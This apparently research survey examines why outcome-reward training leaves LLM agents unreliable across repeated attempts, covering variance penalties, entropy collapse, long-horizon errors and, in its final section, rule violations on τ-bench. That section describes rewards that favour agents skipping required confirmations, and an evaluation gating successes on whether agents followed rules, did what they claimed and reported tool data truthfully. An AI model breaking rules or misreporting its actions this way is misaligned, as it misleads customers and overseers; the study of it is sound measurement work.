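The effect of a variance penalty depends on its size. Subtracting the variance once from average success p gives p − p(1 − p) = p², which is pass^2. Subtracting it twice gives 2p² − p, which falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25. An agent that passes the task one time in five would score −0.12 and could raise that to 0 by failing every time.

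The penalty's effect also depends on which variation it measures. Penalising differences in success rates between tasks would favour the agent with even success rates in the earlier comparison, which had the lower pass^8. If a reward combines several criteria, such as accuracy and format, a penalty on differences between those criteria would not measure whether a second attempt turns out like the first.

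Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, trained agents to behave more alike across attempts without a variance penalty. Their method compares, step by step, two runs that start from the same point in a conversation. A language model that judges whether one statement implies another scores each pair of actions as 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 otherwise. The method then adds up the scores, giving later steps less weight. A small network learns to predict this total from the conversation so far, and the prediction becomes a training reward.

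The researchers tested Qwen models on τ²-bench and ToolSandbox, another benchmark for agents that use tools. Relative variation in the agents' progress scores fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 30.9% on τ²-bench and 50.5% on ToolSandbox. Final task progress improved in all eight. The improvement in progress is encouraging because the reward does not depend on success, so an agent that issued the same wrong refund every time would look perfectly consistent. However, relative variation is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so it also falls when average progress rises and the spread stays the same.

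No published study appears to have trained an agent on pass^k itself and compared it with an average-reward run at equal compute. The explanation that average rewards cause unreliability has therefore not been tested directly. A fair test would start both runs from the same model, one that already passes many tasks most of the time, give them the same tasks and number of rollouts, and measure pass^k on new tasks.

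## Whether entropy collapse removes errors or repeats them

Training on outcome rewards usually makes a model's choices less random. This could help an agent that passes a task on some attempts and fails it on others, because it would act more consistently. But it could also make the agent repeat its mistakes. For example, an airline agent that settles on issuing a refund it should refuse will fail that request on every attempt.

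### How rewarded choices crowd out the alternatives

Suppose the agent in the refund request has looked up the booking. It then refuses with probability 0.75 and refunds with probability 0.25. The entropy of this choice is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or 0.56. If training raises the probability of refusing to 0.99, the entropy falls to 0.06, and only about 8% of groups of eight rollouts contain a refund.

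Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, use an approximate formula for how an update changes entropy. A token with probability π and advantage A changes it in proportion to

−A · (1 − π)² · (ln π + H),

where H is the entropy of the choice before the update. The last factor is positive if π is above e^(−H), which is 0.57 in this example. Rewarding the refusal therefore lowers entropy, because the agent already favours it. Penalising the refund lowers entropy too, since A and the last factor are then both negative. If the refund had been the right answer, rewarding it would have raised entropy at first. The formula treats each token as having its own separate parameter, which is not true of a real model.

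A model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, and when those lead to correct answers, training makes them even more likely. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 training steps and soon came close to zero. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a similarly early collapse in a search agent, at step 30.

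Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same mathematics model and traced the collapse mainly to tokens with a positive advantage. They also found that three features of the training set-up affect it:

- The upper clipping limit. GRPO normally stops rewarding a token once its probability has risen by 20% within a batch, which holds back unlikely tokens that led to a correct answer. Raising the limit to 28% prevented the collapse.
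- The number of updates per batch. More updates made entropy fall faster. They also raised the training reward, but added less than one point to average accuracy on new mathematics problems and lowered pass@64.
- The variety of the training problems. Less varied problems led to lower entropy.

The collapse also made the model's confidence less informative. Before training, the model gave correct answers a higher average probability per token than incorrect ones. GRPO raised both probabilities and narrowed the gap between them. The overconfidence grew when Jin and colleagues changed the reward to push entropy down further, and shrank when they rewarded higher entropy. A company that uses token probabilities to decide which cases to send to staff would miss more of the model's errors after such a collapse.

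### What sharpening does to pass^k

Whether lower entropy raises pass^k depends on which outcome becomes more likely. A simple way to model this sharpening is to cube each outcome's probability and rescale the results to add up to 1. A success rate p then becomes p³/(p³ + (1 − p)³). For a single choice, this is the same as lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 1/3.

| p before | p after | pass^8 before | pass^8 after | pass@8 before | pass@8 after |
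|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 0.001 | Almost 0 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.55 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.43 | 0.99 | Almost 1 | Almost 1 |

If an agent starts with a success rate of 0.7 on half of its tasks and 0.4 on the other half, sharpening raises its average success rate only from 0.55 to 0.58. Pass^8 rises from 0.03 to 0.27, while pass@8 falls from 0.99 to 0.94. Sharpening by itself therefore makes the agent more likely to succeed on every attempt at tasks it usually passes. It also makes the agent fail more consistently on the other tasks, but those contributed almost nothing to pass^8 before sharpening.

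The formula is for an agent with only one way to fail. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time and makes each of six different mistakes 10% of the time, success is its most common outcome, and sharpening raises its success rate from 0.4 to 0.91. If the agent instead made the same mistake the other 60% of the time, sharpening would lower its success rate to 0.23, as in the table.

Real training also differs from sharpening because the reward reinforces successes even when they are in the minority. At p = 0.4, about 98% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures, so GRPO raises the success rate rather than lowering it. Training is more likely to entrench an error when the reward provides no signal against it, either because every rollout fails or because the task was not part of training.

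Lowering the temperature gives a more direct test of sharpening because it leaves the model unchanged. In the computer-use experiments described earlier, removing the randomness raised pass^3 for two models and lowered it for a third. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran agents five times on each of 20 questions that required searching for documents. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 made the agents more consistent but no more accurate. The average number of different action sequences per question fell from 1.7 to 1.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 3.3 to 2.3 for Llama 3.1 70B, while accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 82% for Llama.

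### Random wording and random outcomes

Entropy measures all the variation in a model's text, and much of this has no effect on the result. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of a complete attempt into three parts:

entropy of the outcome + p × (entropy among successes) + (1 − p) × (entropy among failures).

The first part depends only on p and is zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. An agent that always refuses the refund but words the refusal in many different ways has high entropy and a perfect pass^8. If a single token in a 1,000-token reply decides between refusing and refunding, with even odds, and every other token is certain, the average entropy per token is only 0.0007, but pass^8 is 0.004. Training can therefore remove nearly all the entropy while the agent still fails half the time.

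Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO and five variants of it on 8,000 problems. One variant, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training. The table gives results on MATH500, a set of competition problems. "Greedy" (accuracy at temperature 0) and pass@64 are percentages.

| Training | 3B greedy | 3B pass@64 | 7B greedy | 7B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6 | 92.8 | 36.0 | 94.8 |
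| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 71.8 | 93.0 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 89.6 |

GRPO greatly raised greedy accuracy and barely changed pass@64, so it mostly turned occasional successes into the model's usual answer. The untrained 7B model did worse than the smaller one, which suggests that part of the 7B model's gain came from learning the expected answer format. GTPO nearly matched GRPO's greedy accuracy, but its pass@64 was 7.4 points lower for the smaller model and 3.4 points lower for the larger one. The near-total loss of entropy seems to have done little harm to the models' most likely answers and more harm on problems they solve only occasionally. Each figure comes from one training run, and GTPO differs from GRPO in ways other than its effect on entropy.

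Yu and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect answers to the same questions. Incorrect answers had higher token entropy in all 12 comparisons, and in 10 of them the difference was unlikely to be due to chance. This counts against the idea that entropy collapse leaves a model confidently repeating its mistakes, though the extra randomness in incorrect answers could be in their wording.

### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

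If training only sharpens what a model can already do, the untrained model should catch up when both have many attempts. Yue and colleagues reported this pattern for mathematics in 2025. Outcome-reward training raised pass@k when k was small, but the trained and untrained models' scores converged at large k.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the same holds for an agent with a search tool. It introduces pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt can use the tool for at most T rounds. A second round can help where a second attempt cannot, because the agent can use what it found in the first round instead of starting over. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent must first search for the director's name and then use it in another search. An agent limited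 to one search per attempt cannot do this, however many attempts it gets.

They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three sets of 100 test problems:

- mathematics problems without a tool
- comparison questions, which need two searches that the agent can plan from the question itself
- bridge questions, like the one about the director, where the second search depends on the result of the first.

One copy of the model trained with GRPO on 200 comparison and bridge questions, using an outcome reward. Another learned by supervised fine-tuning to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Neither copy trained on mathematics. Each model then attempted every test problem 64 times, with up to five searches per attempt.

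| Problems solved at least once out of 100 | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO | Solved only after GRPO | Solved only before GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

On bridge questions, GRPO lowered the average success rate from 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model overtook the untrained one at about four attempts and led by four points at 64. Sharpening would instead have raised success on single attempts, with the gain disappearing as the number of attempts grew. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training widened the range of problems the agent could solve but made it slightly less reliable.

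Their evidence for wider ability is thin. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. On six mathematics problems, too, only one of the two models succeeded, although neither had trained on mathematics. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would still fail all 64 attempts about 53% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. Nine bridge questions were solvable only after GRPO and one only after supervised fine-tuning, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

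Outcome-reward training did not reduce variety in this study. For each bridge question, Zhai and colleagues counted the different sequences of searches across the 64 attempts. The average was 40.1 for the untrained model, 45.5 after GRPO and 14.7 after supervised fine-tuning. GRPO mostly changed how the agent reasoned about the documents it found, and the agent needed no more rounds of searching than before. Zhai and colleagues describe this as giving more weight to strategies that the untrained model already used occasionally. On that account, the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is partly about how rare a strategy must be before it counts as new.

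The SENTINEL and Terminal-Bench results described earlier also suggest that training agents can do more than sharpen.

The dispute matters less for pass^k than for pass@k, because a problem that an agent solves once in 64 attempts counts fully towards pass@64 and adds almost nothing to pass^8. If Yue and colleagues are right that training mainly makes models succeed more often on problems they can already sometimes solve, the result is disappointing for capability but good for reliability. The bridge questions show the reverse. On the problems it solved at least once, the untrained model succeeded on 47% of attempts and the GRPO model on 41%.

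### Whether failures repeat

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split errors into a systematic part and an inconsistent part. They did this for several models, with at least 30 attempts per task in most experiments. On SWE-bench, where an agent repairs faults in real software, they recorded which unit tests the agent's code passed. Suppose the code passes a given test with probability p, and score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0. The average squared error is then 1 − p, which is the sum of two terms:

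- (1 − p)², the squared bias, or how far the average result is from a pass
- p(1 − p), the variance, or how much results differ between attempts.

Hägele and colleagues divide the variance by the total error. For one test, this ratio is p. Over many tests or tasks, it is the chance that a new attempt succeeds where another has just failed. A low value means that failures tend to repeat.

They found that this inconsistent share grew with the length of the task. On SWE-bench, it was higher for tasks where agents took more actions. To check whether difficulty alone explained this, they also split the attempts at each task into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were much more inconsistent in the longer half, although the two halves had similar average scores. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones, where they may have been less consistent.

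The same measure can show how outcome-reward training affects the remaining failures. For whole tasks, it equals (pass@1 − pass^2)/(1 − pass@1), so the scores from the five earlier before-and-after comparisons are enough to calculate it.

| Training run | Chance that a retry succeeds, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, general tasks | 44% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, SENTINEL | 44% | 57% |
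| Qwen3.8-27B, Thinkingbox | About 28% | About 25% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Thinkingbox | About 18% | About 22% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Thinkingbox | About 4% | About 6% |

The chance that a retry succeeds fell slightly in two runs and rose in three, most clearly with SENTINEL. It should have fallen if training had mainly made the agents repeat their errors. These scores do not measure how far entropy fell in each run, so they can only test the effect of training as a whole, not the effect of entropy collapse alone.

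Current models differ widely on this measure. On the same business tasks, a retry after a failure would succeed about 27% of the time for GPT-5.4 but only about 8% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore usually fails again, but it may make a different error each time, since the scores record only passes and failures.

Mehta compared what agents did on each run. His main experiment gave four models 200 questions with ten runs each. He called a question "consistent-wrong" if the agent's most common answer was wrong and it used at most two different sequences of actions. Such questions made up 61% of those Claude Sonnet 4.5 got wrong and 25% of those Llama 3.1 70B got wrong. The same calculation gives about 46% for GPT-5 and 32% for Gemini 3 Pro. Taking the most common answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two points, because a vote cannot correct a mistake that most runs share.

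The 61% is probably too high, because about 30% of the consistent-wrong answers to the hardest questions were correct but worded differently from the official answer, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Overall, agreement still went with higher accuracy. Agents were right 82% to 87% of the time when they used at most two action sequences, compared with 41% to 65% when they used four or more.

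Software tasks show more repeated failure. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) reports five runs on each of 50 SWE-bench tasks. On 33 tasks, Llama 4 submitted a repair in all five runs and none worked. GPT-5 did the same on 19 tasks. Five attempts are too few to call a task impossible, and the five repairs could have been wrong for different reasons.

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) tested whether agreement between runs predicts success on τ2-bench. They compared one run at temperature 0 with three more at 0.7, using a language model to judge whether each pair of runs reached the same result. For Qwen3.5-9B, which succeeded 74% of the time on airline tasks, a successful run had an 87% chance of agreeing with its reruns more than a failed run did. For gpt-4o-mini, which succeeded 11% of the time on telecom tasks, that chance was 34%, so failed runs tended to agree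 more with their reruns than successful ones did.

This fits the sharpening calculation, in which an agent repeats its most common outcome. But gpt-4o-mini had only 12 successes on the telecom tasks, and a failed run may differ from its reruns only because the reruns succeeded.

### How lost exploration stops further learning

Entropy collapse can do more damage during training than in use. Suppose an agent passes a task only if it takes an unusual step, which it does on 5% of attempts. A group of eight rollouts has a 34% chance of containing a success. If the model puts more probability on its usual approach and the 5% falls to 0.5%, that chance drops to 4%. GRPO can then learn from this task only about one ninth as often, and training may never reinforce the unusual step.

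Jin and colleagues tested this by keeping entropy close to its starting level. Their method rewarded randomness whenever entropy fell below that level and stopped once entropy had recovered. In the ordinary GRPO run, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose quickly and then levelled off. With entropy held up, accuracy kept rising and finished higher. The model did not need to lose entropy to improve, and losing it seems to have stopped further improvement.

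Xu and colleagues instead add up the updates that raise entropy and those that lower it, then rescale the two groups so that their totals match. If the decreases total 3 and the increases total 1, the method halves the decreases and multiplies the increases by 1.5, which makes both 1.5. They report higher final accuracy than with GRPO on six mathematics benchmarks. But in Yu and colleagues' experiments, the methods that kept the most entropy were not consistently the most accurate.

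Entropy collapse is therefore a poor explanation for tasks with mixed results. An agent that passes a task on 15 of 20 attempts still varies too much, and sharpening would usually make it pass more often. Collapse better explains why an agent never passes some tasks, because it can end the search for a solution before training finds one. The evidence for this comes mostly from mathematics, where the problem stays the same on every attempt. In the one agent study that measured variety directly, GRPO did not reduce it.

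## Training on short episodes and failing on long ones

Developers usually limit the number of steps an agent may take in training, because long rollouts are slow and expensive. In use, the agent may face much longer tasks. It has not practised tasks of that length, and each extra step adds a chance that a small error will ruin the attempt.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance at each step of making an error that ruins the attempt. An attempt of n steps then succeeds with probability 0.995^n, and eight attempts all succeed with probability 0.995^(8n).

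| Steps in the task | Success on one attempt | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90% | 45% |
| 100 | 61% | 2% |

Eight attempts at a 20-step task give the agent as many chances to fail as one attempt at a 160-step task. To reach a pass^8 of 90% on a 100-step task, the agent could make an error it doesn't recover from only about once in 7,600 steps.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If the agent made no errors on half of its 100-step tasks and had a 1% error rate per step on the rest, its average error rate would still be 0.5%. But its average success rate would be 68% and its pass^8 would be 50%, because it would always complete the tasks on which it made no errors.

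Reliability also depends on how often an agent repairs its mistakes. An agent that makes a mistake on 2% of its steps and repairs three quarters of them has an unrecovered error rate of 0.5%. If it learned to repair 95% of them, that rate would fall to 0.1%, and pass^8 on the 100-step task would rise from 2% to 45%, even though the agent would make just as many mistakes. Some mistakes can't be repaired, though, such as a mistaken refund that the customer has already received.

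### How success falls as tasks grow longer

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested the compounding argument on nine models, using artificial tasks in which each step depended on earlier ones, such as keeping track of several account balances. A curve with a constant error rate fitted the results better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task.

However, the error rate rose during long attempts, with accuracy per step falling from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third, and agents rarely recovered from an error. In one task, the agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with chains of four links, but its success rate fell to 87% with eight links and 13% with 16. If the error rate had stayed constant, 87% at eight links would have meant about 76% at 16. All the scores on this task are multiples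 of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from only about 15 attempts. The models are also old now.

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) used more realistic tasks. They wrote 396 in software engineering, web research and document processing, and grouped them by how long each would take a person. Ten open models each attempted every task three times with each of two agent programs, giving 23,392 completed attempts. The table shows results for the simpler program. Partial credit is the weighted share of a task's subtasks that the agent completed.

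| | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | 120 minutes or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success, all tasks (%) | 76.3 | 59.8 | 50.5 | 52.1 |
| Partial credit, software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Partial credit, web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Partial credit, documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Every model succeeded less often on the longest tasks than on the shortest, but the size of the drop varied widely. DeepSeek V3's success rate fell from 92.9% to 79.8%, and Qwen3 30B's from 75.8% to 34.3%.

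Longer document tasks were hardly more difficult than shorter ones. Some that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. The number of steps the agent must take therefore seems to affect difficulty more than the time a person would need.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than independent errors would predict, because an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. They assume that tasks of 30 to 120 minutes have about four times as many steps as the shortest ones. If errors were independent, Qwen3 30B's success rate would fall from 75.8% on the shortest tasks to 0.758^4, or 33%, on the longer ones, but it scored 22.2%. However, eight of the other nine models scored higher than the same calculation predicts. The results therefore show a clear decline with duration but don't establish a general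 rule for how fast success declines.

Their other measure of reliability adds little to this. They report that success varied about 2.4 to 2.6 times as much on long tasks as on short ones for the four strongest models, but most of that increase follows from the lower average success rate. When the success rate falls from 94% to 83%, the variance of a pass-or-fail result rises by a factor of 2.4, from about 0.057 to 0.140.

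The published curves show average success, not pass^3, so they do not show how quickly the rate of success on every attempt falls. The researchers also stopped any attempt that used more than 120,000 input tokens, which may have cut off some long tasks that an agent could have finished.

Neither study varied how the models were trained. A model trained on tasks of every length could still do worse on long ones because they offer more chances to fail.

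### Training web agents with different step limits

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) changed the training limit. They used an outcome reward to train Gemma 3 12B to use websites. Their method trained the model to imitate successful rollouts and discarded the failures, whereas GRPO would have penalised them.

In the first experiment, the agent could take at most 5, 10 or 20 steps during training and 30 during testing. The tasks came from WebArena, a set of working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum. Most WebArena tasks need about six steps.

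With a limit of five steps, the agent learned quickly, but its success rate later fell as training continued. In testing, it often stopped too early, with many steps left. The five-step limit counts an attempt that would have succeeded on the eighth step as a failure, so the agent learns only from quick solutions.

With a limit of 20 steps, the agent learned slowly. At first it treated actions such as going back or clicking random links as useful, because they appeared in successful attempts. It became more reliable only after several rounds of training. The longer limit helped on complex sites and made little difference on simple ones.

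These runs differed in the amount of training data as well as in the limit, because a shorter limit produced fewer and shorter successful rollouts. Shen and colleagues note that a lower learning rate would reduce the later fall in performance.

They then tried a curriculum that raised the step limit from 10 to 30 during training. The success rate was 32.25% when the limit rose by 10 steps per round and 29.50% when it rose by one. The test set had only 62 tasks, so this is a difference of less than two tasks.

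A larger experiment used 128,000 generated tasks on real websites and 11,000 on the WebArena sites. A language model judged whether each training attempt had succeeded and agreed with WebArena's own checks 88.9% of the time. The table gives average success on two benchmarks.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager (%) | WebArena (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8 | 18.3 |
| 10 | 59.1 | 23.8 |
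| 30 | 45.2 | 19.0 |
| Raised from 10 to 30 | 64.8 | 26.1 |

Training with a 30-step limit from the start made the agent worse on WebVoyager than no training, because it began to explore aimlessly. The curriculum gave the best average on both benchmarks, though its 2.3-point lead over the 10-step limit on WebArena could be due to chance.

The curriculum also lowered success rates on some sites. On Amazon, the agent trained with it succeeded on 48.3% of tasks, compared with 74.1% for the agent trained with the 10-step limit. On GitHub, the figures were 45.2% and 70.9%. The curriculum-trained agent sometimes left a site to search elsewhere instead of using the site's own filters, and picked up misleading information. Each site has only about 33 test tasks, but the differences are large.

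*From Player to Master* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from longer episodes. It used GRPO to train a model that keeps notes for an agent across repeated games, with rollouts of either two or five turns. The model trained on five-turn rollouts did better over ten consecutive games, and its lead grew as the games went on. Neither this study nor the one by Shen and colleagues reports pass^k.

### From four steps to sixteen

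An agent may also handle short tasks perfectly but fail at longer tasks of the same kind. Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, using simple workflows that sort, filter and rearrange tables. At each step, the agent saw all the tables produced so far and chose between two suggested actions. It could make up to twice as many calls as the task required, and rejected calls did no damage.

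Researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on four-step workflows, then tested it on workflows of different lengths, with 20 at each length. For comparison, they also trained separate copies of the model at each length.

| Training | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Four-step workflows only | 20/20 | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Workflows of the same length as the test | 20/20 | 20/20 | 17/20 |

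Compounding errors do not fully explain this drop. In a separate test, the researchers restored the correct tables before every step so that earlier mistakes could not affect later choices. After the fourth step, the model trained on four-step workflows still chose correctly only 68.8% of the time in eight-step workflows and 50.4% in 16-step ones, the latter about as good as guessing between the two available actions.

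The extra steps mattered largely because they changed what the model saw. When the researchers showed the model only the contents of the tables needed for the next action, the same model completed all 20 eight-step workflows and 18 of the 20 longer ones. This view also indicated which tables were relevant. But when the researchers named those tables and still showed everything, the model completed only 7 of the 20 workflows at 16 steps, up from 0.

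Showing an agent less does not always help. In Mittal's experiments, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the agent saw only a shortened history, which left out some of its own earlier work. By contrast, the shorter view used by Nie, Lan and colleagues kept all the table contents needed for the next step.

The experiment shows that skill on short tasks may not carry over to longer ones, but because the workflow training was supervised, it does not show that reinforcement learning causes the problem. Nie, Lan and colleagues also point out that the experiment cannot test how well a model learns from a single final reward.

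### Why long episodes are hard to learn from

The obvious remedy is to train on longer tasks, but the agent then makes many more decisions for each outcome reward. That makes it harder to work out which decisions caused the result, a problem called credit assignment.

Suppose an agent must make 100 correct decisions to complete a task, and gets each one right 99% of the time. It succeeds on about 37% of attempts. If a failed attempt runs to the end, it contains on average 1.6 wrong decisions and 98.4 right ones, and GRPO penalises them all equally. The right decisions also appear in successful attempts, so the mistaken penalties average out over enough attempts, but longer tasks require more attempts for this to happen.

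Zhang describes a more precise way to measure the effect of one decision. The trainer saves the exact situation before the decision, tries two different actions from there, and compares the final rewards over many continuations. For the airline agent, this would mean restoring both the booking database and the simulated customer. Without such a comparison, the trainer may not be able to tell from the recorded conversation and its result even whether an action helped or did harm, because something outside the record could have affected both the action and the result.

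Long tasks also produce more groups in which every rollout has the same result, and these groups give no training signal. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing each stage of a task. With four stages, it succeeds 6% of the time, and a group of eight rollouts has a 40% chance of containing a success. With eight stages, it succeeds 0.4% of the time, and the group's chance of containing a success falls to 3%. *h1* (2025) avoids this by joining simple mathematics problems into chains and starting training with short chains. The model learns single steps first and then how to combine them, and the gains carried over to harder mathematics.

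Reinforcement learning on complete attempts at very long tasks is also impractical because one attempt can take more than 12 hours, according to *KLong* (2026). The paper's method starts with a short time limit and raises it in stages.

To save time, some training systems keep updating the model while rollouts are still running. *RTPO* (2026) explains that this causes particular trouble in long tasks because each action affects what the agent sees next, so the updated model might never reach the later situations in an old rollout. GRPO's clipping does not correct this mismatch.

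### When longer training makes an agent less reliable

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, measured repeated success after training on recordings of different lengths. They trained four versions of Qwen3-8B to imitate a stronger model's recorded attempts at command-line tasks. Each version learned from the same set of about 59,400 recordings, cut off after about 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens depending on the version. Each version then tried every task in Terminal-Bench eight times.

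| Maximum length in training (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved all eight times | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Training time (hours) | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

Longer training examples improved every-attempt success up to 12,000 tokens. Beyond that, the total number of successful attempts stayed almost the same, but results improved on 11 tasks and got worse on 13. The gains came mainly on tasks where the agent had to recover from an error. For instance, it repaired an old Fortran build in seven of eight attempts, up from three.

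Agents trained on longer examples did worse on some tasks that an agent trained on shorter examples already handled well. The 8,000-token version wrote a simple web scraper correctly on all eight attempts, while the 12,000-token version succeeded on three and the 16,000-token version on five. In failed attempts, the 16,000-token version often produced a working program, noticed a minor formatting problem and then broke the program while trying to fix it. Practice at recovery had also taught the agent to keep working when it should have stopped.

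Starting with short examples helped, as it had with the web agents. Dang and colleagues trained the 8,000-token version further on longer examples, up to 16,000 tokens. Successful attempts rose to 123, and the agent solved six tasks on all eight attempts, compared with four after training at 16,000 tokens from the start. But a difference of two tasks is small, and the two-stage version also trained on many of the examples more times. All these results come from supervised training.

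In a second experiment, on simulated science tasks, Nie, Lan and colleagues also found that a model did worse when its training included longer examples. A 27-billion-parameter model trained only on short tasks completed 46 of 90 attempts at tasks of mixed length, compared with 27 for a model trained on all lengths. The model trained on short tasks still completed only five of 30 attempts at the long ones. The two models' training data differed in variety as well as length, so length may not explain the whole difference.

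A model trained on short episodes can still succeed on longer problems. In *Reasoning Cache*, Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with a budget of 16,000 tokens. In both training and testing, the model regularly summarised its work, discarded the full text and continued from the summary. When the researchers let it use about 512,000 tokens, its accuracy on a competition rose from 40% to nearly 70%. Each stretch of reasoning stayed within the length the model had practised, even though the whole solution was far longer. The model did not use tools, so this method may not work as well for an agent whose early actions have lasting effects.

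Agents can also be unreliable when tasks are short. Thinkingbox tasks average 4.4 to 8.8 actions, depending on the domain, yet pass^20 was below 50% for every model. With an unrecovered error rate of 0.5% per action, an agent would complete an 8.8-action task on about 96% of attempts. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts across the benchmark. Compounding alone would produce that average only if the error rate were roughly 5% to 9% per action, so long episodes cannot be the main reason for failures on tasks like these.

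Shen and colleagues varied the step limit during training but reported only average success, while Dang and colleagues measured repeated success but used supervised training. To isolate the effect of episode length, researchers could train copies of one model with the same outcome reward, tasks and amount of computing, changing only the step limit. They would then measure pass^k on new short and long tasks. If short episodes cause the unreliability, the copies should do about equally well on the short tasks, and those trained with higher limits should have a higher pass^k on the long ones.

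## Policy violations that the outcome reward misses or rarely sees

Domain rules cover what an agent may do and how it must do it. An outcome reward can discourage a violation only if the violation changes the result and the agent commits it during training.

### Hidden, visible and rare violations

In τ-bench's retail tasks, an agent that skips the required confirmation but processes the right return commits a hidden violation, because it still earns the full reward. An airline agent that grants a refund it should refuse commits a visible violation. The booking ends in the wrong state, so the attempt scores 0 and GRPO penalises it like any other failure.

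Outcome rewards can even reinforce hidden violations. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four ask for a required confirmation and two of them succeed, while the other four skip it and three succeed. The average advantage is −0.26 for the rollouts that asked and +0.26 for those that didn't, so GRPO makes skipping the confirmation more likely. If all eight had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero and training on the group would have changed nothing.

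A violation that the outcome reward detects may also be rare. If an agent wrongly issues a refund on 2% of attempts, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains such a refund is 1 − 0.98^8, or about 15%. The other 85% of groups give GRPO no violation to penalise. Even if the agent makes no other mistakes, it will succeed on twenty attempts in a row only about 67% of the time.

Much rarer violations have little effect on pass^k. At a rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of groups contain the violation, but all twenty attempts still succeed 98% of the time. A violation can do more harm if it is rare in training but common in use. For example, if few simulated customers argue with a refusal but many real ones do, training may seldom penalize the agent for giving in.

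τ2-bench leaves the same gap. *SpeechGym* (2026) uses the benchmark's scoring program unchanged as the reward for training voice agents. None of the program's checks covers how the agent conducted the conversation.

### How many successes contain a violation

To find hidden violations, someone has to examine the conversation as well as the result. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, introduced a method for this called Procedure-Aware Evaluation. It scores an agent on four axes:

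- utility, or whether the agent completed the task according to the benchmark's own check
- efficiency, which covers time, tokens, tool calls and redundant steps
- interaction quality, which includes tone, protection of personal data and how well the agent served the customer
- procedural integrity, or whether the agent followed the rules and told the truth.

The method then applies six gates. A successful attempt counts as compliant only if the agent:

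1. followed the domain rules in its actions
2. described those rules accurately
3. did what it claimed to have done
4. reported prices, dates and other data as the tools returned them
5. respected the customer's stated wishes
6. answered the customer's questions or explained why it couldn't.

Cao and colleagues tested three models on τ-bench, with four attempts at each task. GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, and GPT-5 judged the transcripts with access to the domain rules and the expected result. All figures in the table are percentages.

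| Model and domain | Average success | Compliant success | Successes with a violation | pass^4 | Compliant pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79 | 58 | 27 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 27 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61 | 27 | 56 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
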